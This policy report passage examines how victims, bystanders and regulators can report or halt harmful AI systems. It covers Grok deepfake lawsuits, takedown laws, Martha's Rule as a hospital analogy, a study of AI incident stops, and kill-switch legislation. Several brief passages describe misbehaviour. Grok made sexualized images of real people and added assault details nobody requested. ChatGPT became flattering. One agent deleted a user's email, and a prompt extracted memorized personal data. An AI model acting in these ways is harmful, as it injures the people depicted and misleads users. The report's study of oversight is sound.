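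Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is asking a court to make xAI delete sexualized images of her and take permanent technical measures to stop Grok from generating images of her. She publicly condemned the use of AI to undress women on January 6, and users began requesting sexualized images of her about five days later, so her criticism may have made her a target. Her claim also describes a video in which Grok added details of an assault that no user had requested, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

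This would spare Asato from reporting each new image, but it would protect only her. It might also require xAI to keep a record of her face so Grok could recognize her. A rule against sexualizing any real person without proof of consent would protect people who cannot afford a lawsuit, without requiring xAI to keep records of faces.

Regulators can also lack authority over the tool that makes the images. Ofcom said in February that it could investigate the spread of images on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not generally cover what a chatbot makes for one person in private. Perez found a similar pattern in his study of AI incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to order it, while cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means.

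X itself could have used upheld abuse reports to decide when to pause Grok's photo editing. Grok posted the images from its own account, so X could have counted the reports about that account that moderators upheld. After, say, 100 upheld reports in a day, X could have paused edits to photos of people until staff had investigated. If the pause had proved unnecessary, users would have been unable to make those edits for a few hours.

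### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person depicted a stronger way to flag an image. It became law on May 19, 2025, and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had another year to prepare for the removal rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. So the rules were not yet in force when Grok's images spread.

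A valid request has four parts, which Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists on its own form:

1. A physical or electronic signature.
2. Enough information to find the image, such as a web address.
3. A brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication.
4. Contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. It can search for copies with a hash, a short code that software calculates from an image file. Identical files have the same hash, but cropping an image or changing one pixel usually changes the hash. Some systems use hashes that still match after small changes.

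A hash of an old image won't reliably match a new one that Grok makes from the same photo, so each new version could need its own removal request. St. Clair's lawsuit, for example, describes users asking Grok to add tattoos to an existing image of her.

The Act also covers only images that show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside it. Many of Grok's images were of this kind, so X might not have had to remove them even if the rules had been in force.

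The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rules, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) recommends that platforms give each request a tracking number and send updates to the person who made it. This would help people like St. Clair show when they reported an image and how long it stayed up.

The FTC reminded large platforms, including X, of the deadline to comply with the Take It Down Act (ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). It then sent warning letters to 12 companies whose AI tools manipulate images, because they appeared to have no proper process for removal requests (GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*). Someone who gets no response within 48 hours can report the platform on a government website (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC would then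 be enforcing only the removal of the images, so the tool that made them could keep running.

### How notices work in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content and lets anyone report it, not just the person depicted. Under Article 16, the person reporting should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and include their name and email address. People reporting child sexual abuse do not have to identify themselves. The platform must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, but the article sets no deadline in hours.

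A platform that receives a sufficiently clear notice can lose its protection from liability, because it can no longer claim it didn't know about the content. It must also tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. If it removes a post, it must generally tell the person who posted it why and give them a way to complain.

Article 22 requires platforms to handle notices from trusted flaggers sooner than other notices, though the platform still decides what to do about each one. Trusted flaggers are organizations that a national regulator has recognized for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. They can lose this status if they send many inaccurate notices.

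Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users temporarily, after a warning, if they frequently post clearly illegal content. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

The European Commission's Grok case focuses more on Grok's features than on how X handles abuse notices. Since January 26, the Commission has been investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding those features (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). It did not order immediate measures because X had been adjusting its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. Offlimits' test six weeks later suggests that the Commission's confidence in those adjustments was premature. People can also complain to their national regulator.

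Speed alone is a poor measure of a reporting system, because a moderator can reject a valid report in seconds. In Britain, X promised Ofcom in May that it would review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours (Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*). By October X had met its targets for faster review, but Ofcom was still concerned about how it handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

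Those targets do not cover intimate images. Ofcom's investigation into X's handling of illegal content, including intimate images, was still open in October and had produced no findings (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)).

### False and coordinated reports

The US removal rules are months old, but platforms have handled copyright notices for decades. Many of those notices are unreliable. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined samples of notices sent to Google. Nearly 30% of the automated notices they studied were questionable, and about 4% targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work.

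In a separate sample of Google image search requests, roughly 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and without those requests the share fell to about 37%. Suspending a single frequent abuser, as Article 23 allows, can therefore make the remaining notices much more reliable.

Some people send false reports to silence others. In 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds or sometimes thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government. The network also created fake accounts posing as its targets, then reported the real accounts as fake.

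The number of reports is therefore weak evidence. The seven alarms that sounded in different parts of the train at Holland Park came from people who were there, but seven reports on a social network may come from one person with seven accounts. A platform can merge reports about the same image into one case, handle the most serious kinds of report first and give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate. It should then judge the image itself, regardless of how many people have complained.

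Reports about intimate images are hard to judge because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. A signed statement from that person is often the best evidence available, but it is easy to fake. A platform that doubts a report therefore needs a quick way to check that the sender is the person in the image, preferably without collecting additional sensitive photos.

### The objection to fast removal

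Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the incentives in the TAKE IT DOWN Act would lead platforms to delete lawful posts. If a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid, ignoring it would carry an expected cost of about $2,650, assuming the FTC penalized every violation. Removing the post costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects removals made in good faith.

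The Act does not require platforms to let the person who posted an image contest its removal, and it sets no specific penalty for false requests. A politician, for example, could use it to seek the removal of an embarrassing but lawful picture. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

The argument for removing images quickly is that delay also harms the person depicted. Other people can save and repost an intimate image within minutes, so removing it after a month of careful review may come too late to help. Nobody can make strangers forget a sexual image they have seen, whereas a platform can restore a satirical drawing or news photo it removed by mistake.

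That is a good reason to act quickly, but not to make every removal final. A platform could hide the image within 48 hours and then let the poster challenge the decision, with a penalty for anyone who knowingly made a false request. The victim's image would disappear just as quickly, and a false request would hide a lawful post only briefly.

Bans on the function raise a larger free-speech question, because they stop images before anyone has judged them. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns such tools but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The Amsterdam order is narrower and covers only nonconsensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material.

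### Reports about how a model behaves

Someone who notices a pattern in a model's behavior needs to report the model instead of one output. The most common tool, a thumbs-down or report button beneath each reply, is easy to use but usually sends the company a complaint about a single answer.

User feedback can both cause a problem and help correct it, as shown by an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's pre-launch tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse. People may give an answer a thumbs-up because it is pleasant, so ratings are a poor substitute for asking users what went wrong.

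Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, encourage more careful reports. They began in conventional software security, and OpenAI's first program, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's replies. In 2024, Anthropic started offering up to $15,000 for methods that could bypass its models' safeguards across many topics. Payments help attract skilled testers, but a person depicted in a fake image is unlikely to find such a program or meet its rules.

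A report can also lead to a fix that is too narrow. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later stopped complying with such requests, but blocking them does not remove the memorized text from the model.

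Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more organized system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outsiders would file standard reports that identify the system and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared center would pass each report to every company that might have the same problem, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

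Outside groups would especially need legal protection to test whether an AI produces sexual images of children. Making such images is a crime in many countries, even for testing, so a group cannot simply repeat Offlimits' experiment to check whether Grok still produces them.

The ChatGPT cases show that outside reports can change a model, sometimes within days, but not how often this happens, because these are only cases where the company responded and the public heard about it. To measure that, developers would have to publish how many reports they received about each kind of flaw, how many they confirmed, and what they changed.

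They would also need to test the fix with the method in the original report. Offlimits made its video from one photo, using a feature open to users, so xAI could have run the same test before assuring a court that its safeguards worked.

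## Hospital families who can call an emergency team

In England, relatives of a hospital patient can call in an emergency team if they think ward staff are missing signs that the patient is getting worse. Hospitals count what happens after each call, whereas AI operators seldom publish similar figures on what happens after someone halts or flags an agent.

Martha's Rule, which lets hospital families call an emergency team, is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who injured her pancreas on a bicycle handlebar in 2021. She developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at King's College Hospital in London. Her mother repeatedly warned staff that she was deteriorating, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Martha’s Rule and the perioperative team*. A coroner ruled that Martha would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills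 and Paul Laity, campaigned for a way for families to get help when staff do not listen, and hospitals began introducing Martha's Rule in May 2024.

### How a relative asks for a review

The procedure has three steps, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*:

1. A patient or relative who notices a change tells the staff on the ward.
2. If they still feel that nobody is dealing with it, they call a dedicated number, which the hospital displays on posters and its website.
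3. A different team reviews the patient urgently. This is typically the critical care outreach team, whose specialists look after seriously ill patients on ordinary wards.

Ward staff can make the same call if their colleagues are not responding. They must also ask every patient at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. England's acute hospitals must have all of this in place by March 31, 2027.

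A relative's call flags a concern to a team that can order a scan or a transfer, which the relative cannot do. Treatment doesn't halt while the team examines the patient, so a mistaken call does little harm.

Hospitals have a form of self-monitoring, the early warning score. Nurses record measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high enough score triggers a review. Relatives may notice a problem earlier from signs that the score does not include, such as a child's confusion or loss of appetite.

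### What the calls found

NHS England's latest full figures show that hospitals received 16,160 calls from September 2024 to May 2026, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. In this table, "acute deterioration" means a rapid worsening of the patient's health.

| Subject and result of the call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Acute deterioration: transfer or specialist referral | 664 | 4% |
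| Acute deterioration: other change in treatment | 2,301 | 14% |
| Acute deterioration: no change in treatment | 2,021 | 13% |
| Other clinical concern, such as delayed medication | 4,208 | 26% |
| Communication or discharge planning | 4,107 | 25% |
| Anything else | 2,859 | 18% |

Calls about acute deterioration made up 31% of the total, and 18% of all calls led to a change in treatment for deterioration. Another 51% were about delays, poor communication and similar problems. Many of these problems needed fixing by staff, though they were not emergencies.

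Many of the transfers were less dramatic than they sound. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), a press release about slightly earlier figures, called them "potentially life-saving interventions". NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists 574 transfers, of which only 200 were to intensive care or a high-dependency unit and another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. About one call in 67 put a patient in intensive or high-dependency care.

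Up to March, 29% of calls from families were about acute deterioration, compared with 60% of calls from staff. But families called so much more often that they identified 2,814 cases, while staff identified 1,153. A hospital that judged callers only by their accuracy would have closed the route that identified more cases.

### How many calls it takes to find a missed case

In the year to May 2026, the early warning score would not have triggered a review in 82% of the calls about acute deterioration.

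Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals received 9,267 calls and found 254 serious missed cases, or one for every 36 calls. In these cases, the patient needed a transfer or specialist referral, but the last score before the call was too low to trigger a review. If any change in treatment counts, there were 1,248 missed cases, or one for every seven calls.

A stricter definition would count only patients who went to intensive or high-dependency care. NHS England does not publish their scores separately. If the score missed about three-quarters of them, the same share as for all transfers, it took roughly 90 calls to find one patient it had missed.

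These are the cases that callers added to those the score detected. We can't say what share of all missed cases they represent, because nobody has counted the patients whom both the score and the callers missed. One estimate suggests that callers reach a small part of the problem. According to *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule*, failure to manage patients with clear signs of deterioration may cause 620 avoidable deaths a month in England. Even if each of the 664 transfers had prevented a death, that would be about 32 deaths prevented a month.

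### Would staff have noticed anyway?

A low score does not prove that staff had overlooked the patient. A nurse may already have been worried, a doctor may have been waiting for a blood test, or the next set of measurements might have raised the score.

NHS England recorded scores again when the outreach team did its review. In 222 of 332 transfers, or about two-thirds, the score at that point would still not have triggered a review. The figures cannot show what would have happened a few hours later.

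The calculation may also leave out some patients whom the calls helped. In 90 transfers, the score before the call was high enough to trigger a review. Some of those patients may have been waiting for a review that nobody had arranged, which is the kind of failure Martha's Rule is meant to correct.

Suppose staff would have noticed half of the 254 missed cases in time. Finding each of the others would then have taken 73 calls. If each review took an hour (an invented figure), that would be 73 hours of a specialist's time to find one seriously ill patient whom the ward would otherwise have missed, which still seems worthwhile.

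None of this shows that the rule saves lives, because there is no control group. A patient who moves to another ward after a call might have recovered without moving. Hospitals also classify their own calls, and one patient can account for several.

SafetyNet's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a three-year national study, now under way, to track deaths, intensive care admissions and other outcomes over time at all 221 hospital sites. The rule was introduced gradually, so researchers can compare hospitals that started in 2024 with those that started later. But the first hospitals volunteered, so they may already have been better at listening to families.

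### Similar schemes in other countries

Hospital schemes that let families call an emergency team have existed for two decades. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of 22 schemes. Seventeen studies used qualitative methods such as interviews, 13 used quantitative methods and five used both. The table shows how some of the best-known schemes work and what researchers examined.

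| Scheme | Who responds to a call | What the studies examined |
|---|---|---|
| Condition H, or Condition Help, United States | The hospital's rapid response team | The launch at a California hospital; callers, reasons and outcomes in Pennsylvania; families' understanding after scripted teaching in North Carolina |
| Ryan's Rule, Queensland | A clinical reviewer, usually reached through a government hotline and a hospital contact | Reasons and outcomes for surgical patients at ten hospitals; clinicians' and callers' experiences at a regional hospital |
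| Call 4 Concern, England | The critical care outreach team | Use, workload and feedback over a first year; referrals over seven years |

Like Martha's Rule, Ryan's Rule was introduced after a child died, in this case Ryan Saunders. These studies mostly describe what happened after a scheme began, so they have the same weakness as the English figures.

In *Developing and Evaluating the Success of a Family Activated Medical Emergency Team* (2014), one of the studies in the review, Patrick Brady and colleagues followed calls at an Ohio children's hospital for six years. Families made 83 calls, just over one a month. As in England, families were less accurate than professionals, but about 24% of their calls still ended with the child going to intensive care, compared with 60% of clinicians' calls.

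### The flood of calls

Although any worried relative can call the number, calls have not so far overwhelmed the people who answer them nationally. Hospitals received 1,678 calls in July 2026, the most in any month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). That is an average of fewer than two calls a week at each of the 221 sites.

Seven hospital trusts tested the rule in emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026. It might have been harder to run there, since these departments are full of anxious people who have waited for hours, but the trusts received 69 calls in total and needed no additional clinical staff. The health service now plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028.

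But calls are still increasing. Sites that reported figures received an average of fewer than two a month in September 2024 and more than five in March 2026. An average can also hide a struggling hospital. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha’s Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse wrote that their hospital had run a similar service for six years, typically getting five to ten calls a month from genuinely worried people. The nurse said that as more people heard of the rule, more began to call about complaints and waiting times.

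Confusion probably explains some of this. Many of the 115 people surveyed for Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* (2026) confused the rule with services such as PALS, which helps patients with complaints. The nurse wants hospitals to set clearer expectations and offer a suitable route for other problems.

Someone could also sort the calls before they reach the outreach team, as a manager did in a Michigan scheme in the review. This would protect the team's time but add another person who could dismiss a frightened parent. It would be safer to redirect callers only when they agree that they are not worried about the patient's health.

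### Who does not call

Too few calls may be a bigger problem than too many. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, mostly through the news. People with a higher education were four times more likely to know about it. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, outlines an independent evaluation at three trusts, which also found barriers for people who struggle with English, belong to ethnic minorities, have poor literacy or are isolated.

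The call figures only partly match this. Patients from the poorest fifth of areas were overrepresented, accounting for 25.8% of deterioration calls but 21.3% of hospital care. They may have been sicker, or the hospitals that joined first may have served poorer areas. About 4% of deterioration calls concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but there is no matching figure for all inpatients, so it is unclear whether that is low.

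Patients and families need the confidence to call the team as well as the knowledge of how to do it. Déom and colleagues found that they often feared damaging their relationship with the staff caring for them. Some felt that raising an alarm was not their role, or trusted staff to notice problems. Patients can also forget the procedure when they become seriously ill and need it.

The daily question avoids some of this, because staff start the conversation. It prompted 448 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 71% of the calls where staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. The question still only works if the nurse passes on the answer, so patients need the phone number too.

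### What made the calls workable

The most important condition was that someone outside the ward responded. If the call had gone back to the doctors the family was questioning, they could have just repeated their decision. But the outreach team works for the same hospital, and it can dismiss a family too. *Getting rights right*, an ethics paper written just after the government committed to the rule, argued that a right to another opinion would not make unwilling staff listen.

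Each hospital also has a single number for the whole building, so a relative does not have to work out which specialist to ask for. But there is no national number, so the relative has to find that hospital's number while worrying about the patient.

Finally, the rule carries no penalty for a mistaken call. With about 36 calls for each serious missed case, a penalty would fall mostly on people who had acted reasonably, and it would deter relatives already afraid of annoying staff.

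Hospitals also already employed specialists who could respond, knew where to find the patient, and could examine them in person. People who report an AI system may have nobody comparable to call, so these figures cannot predict how well a similar line would work for them.

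## What has stopped harmful AI systems, and what the law requires

AI has no equivalent of NHS England's count of calls and their results. The closest substitute is Perez's study of what stopped AI systems that had caused harm. It uses the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalog of reported harms and near misses.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the same questions about 1,400 incidents. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. For these, the models recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez settled most disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided those about AI agents or physical harm.

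### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. The table divides the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
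| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest way of stopping a harmful system. Companies and public bodies stopped the rest. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

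An incident can count as "no stop" even if someone reacted to it. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. That rule is hard to apply consistently. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian.

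### Whether users or bystanders raised the alarm

The study does not show how many of the 241 stops began with a user or a bystander. The coding scheme included a question about who triggered each stop, but Perez did not score the answers separately, and the technical supplement has no breakdown of them. The published categories show only who or what carried out the stop. If a company withdrew a chatbot because thousands of users complained, the incident would appear as a private decision.

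The court orders are slightly more informative, because someone had to bring each case. In Australia, Deanna Amato challenged a debt that an automated government system had raised against her, and a court set it aside in 2019. By then the government had already stopped raising debts by that method. Prosecutors and campaign groups also bring cases, so the 41 court orders can't all be counted as stops that ordinary people obtained.

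Without a record of who noticed each failure first, the study also cannot provide an estimate of added detection.

### Why nothing stopped the rest

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. "Available" means that someone, possibly only the operator, could have activated it, so the 340 is not a count of cases in which people walked past a stop button, as the commuters did at Davis station.

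In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible but something it required was missing. In 506 of them, the means to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make the operator do so. For example, courts in the United States used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, for years in bail and sentencing decisions while researchers and defendants disputed its accuracy and fairness. Anyone running COMPAS could have switched it off, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether to.

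The remaining 126 incidents lacked a technical element. They include 30 of the 35 cases involving AI agents and 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm. The 30 agent cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system.

A law that lets bystanders order a halt would therefore do little for someone facing a robot they have no way to stop. But the technical problems vary widely. For the mall robot, Perez says the missing technology was real-time hazard detection, which engineers would have had to develop. A red button on the robot's side would have needed no new technology, although someone would have had to press it before the robot reached the child.

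AI agents were stopped in 32% of the 120 incidents involving them, compared with 18% for systems that did not act independently. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How reliable the figures are

The database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a passenger stops a driverless taxi before it hits anything, there may be no news story and no entry. The true share of failures that someone stops is therefore probably higher than 20%, but nobody knows by how much.

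The two models also disagreed often. In 80% of incidents they gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, and in 60% they gave the same answer about whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Scores on this scale can be low even when raters often agree, if most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Agreement between the models did not guarantee a correct answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

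The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that what was mainly missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Without those cases, there are 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, and the legal share falls from 80% to 58%.

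That rule matters much less for AI agents, whose incidents in the database seldom involve deepfakes. But the agent sample is small. It has only 35 cases, many involving vehicles, so it provides little evidence about the software agents that people now use for email and shopping.

### What the law provides

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit them to delay developing or releasing a model in some circumstances, but not to halt one that is already running.

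The table shows what an ordinary person can set in motion under the main laws and proposals.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What an ordinary person can set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Complaints possible since August 2026; the stop button and the duty to suspend start in December 2027 at the earliest | A complaint that someone has broken the Act |
| Korea's two framework acts | In force | A complaint, which may lead to an investigation |
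| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | An incident report, after which an agency may suspend the system |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | The end of the user's own session |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A report that state officials may review |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Introduced in July 2026 | Nothing directly |
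| PAUSE Act, California | Not enacted | A pause in a chatbot's replies, if the user's messages suggest a crisis |

### The European Union's stop button

The AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. These people work for the operator, which the Act calls the deployer. Neither job applicants nor public authorities can press the button.

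Article 26 requires operators to suspend their use of a system, and to inform the developer and the authorities, if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when used according to its instructions. A hospital that found such a fault in a diagnostic system would have to stop using it, but could not make other hospitals stop.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

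Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. The deadline is normally 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a report leads to an investigation and corrective measures. This duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems are among those postponed, so it has probably had little practical effect so far.

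Someone harmed by an AI system cannot file one of these reports, but can complain under Article 85, which also took effect in August. The complaint goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority must take it into account, but has no deadline for deciding what to do. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, but a system can hurt someone without breaking any rule. If the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, it can require the operator to remove the risk.

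Complaints about popular chatbots may take longer because the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the office should reply within four months on whether it intends to. That may be too slow to stop an agent like Summer Yue's, which worked through her inbox in minutes.

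Complaints could have more effect under a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban by failing to take reasonable measures to prevent such images and to correct reported misuse. Reports that a tool like Grok keeps producing these images could therefore become evidence that the tool violates the ban.

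### Emergency powers in Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct emergency power. If people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" from the developer, the company providing the service, or a user. The recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Ordinary users cannot demand a shutdown themselves.

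Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because every agency has it and none has prepared to use it. A person who saw a dangerous system would first have to work out which agency to contact, and that agency might never have handled such a request.

Under Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, the science minister can investigate a suspected violation after a report or complaint, and can then order the company to end it. This is useful for a persistent fault, but an investigation is too slow to stop an agent that is causing harm now.

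Vietnam's law is the only one of these that requires users to report incidents. Users and operators must record and promptly report serious incidents, and developers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The reporting duty does not mention bystanders. A government agency can order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. This is the clearest legal route from a user's report to a halt, but the agency decides whether to order the suspension.

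China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, require companies to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Perez leaves this rule out of the count because the system keeps running for everyone else. But for the user it may be the most useful stop in any of these laws, because nobody else has to agree that something is wrong.

### Reports and proposals in the United States

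California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most advanced models. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so increases the risk of a catastrophe. Yue's deleted email would not qualify. The public is unlikely to see a model deceiving its developer, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

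California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it doesn't give any agency the power to halt the model, and Perez points out that it doesn't specify what officials should do with a report. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the state publishes only an anonymous annual summary, so someone who reports a problem can't look up whether others have reported the same one.

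The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add the missing power. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and those that defy an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

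Perez notes that this power would be available only after an incident, and that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. A member of the public could try to alert the department, but only the Secretary could start the process.

California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have covered companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or support. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator working for the company had reviewed the messages. The user would have triggered the halt without asking for it, and might not have wanted it. Someone in distress could have lost the only conversation they were having, so the speed of the review would have mattered.

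Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. These laws require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to crisis services, but none requires the company to end a conversation.

### Whether the law leaves bystanders out

Perez argues that AI laws differ from older safety rules by "writing the bystander out as a source of legally valid knowledge".

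None of these laws gives bystanders a way to halt an AI agent, like the stop button on an escalator. China's rule lets users leave a conversation, but that doesn't help a person whom someone else's agent is harassing, because that person isn't in a conversation with it.

A bystander can complain under the EU's AI Act, prompt an investigation in Korea or file a report in California. These laws all accept information from outsiders, but none guarantees that anyone will act on it. California's officials may leave a report from the public unread, and the EU's authorities can take a complaint into account and then do nothing.

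Perez's result also depends on the choice of laws, which left out vehicle rules and bans on particular outputs. Those are among the areas where outsiders have gained the most power. Emergency crews in California can have a driverless taxi immobilized, and a person shown in an intimate image can start a 48-hour deadline for its removal. Lawmakers seem more willing to give outsiders power over a specific, familiar harm than over AI systems in general.

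### The case for leaving the decision to operators and officials

A bystander can often see that something is wrong without knowing the cause or what else depends on the system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported concerns about what would happen to businesses that rely on a model if the government shut it down. Those businesses could include a hospital or a water company.

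Even experts can disagree about whether a stop is justified. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after the company trained a filter to block the method. A member of the public would have had far less information to judge the dispute with.

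False alarms would also add up quickly if anyone could halt a widely used model. If 100 million people used it and one in a million pressed a stop button for no good reason each day, there would be 100 false alarms a day. If each one stopped the model for 10 minutes and they never overlapped, it would be off for almost 17 hours a day.

This is a decisive argument against giving every user a button that stops the model for everyone, but it does not apply to a button that stops one robot or one user's agent, because a false alarm there affects few people.

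### The case against letting companies judge themselves

The main objection to relying on operators is that they have to judge their own failures. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the operator decides whether it has reason to think a system is dangerous, using instructions the developer wrote. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and so whether it should withdraw the model. Either company may lose money if it stops using the system or withdraws the model.

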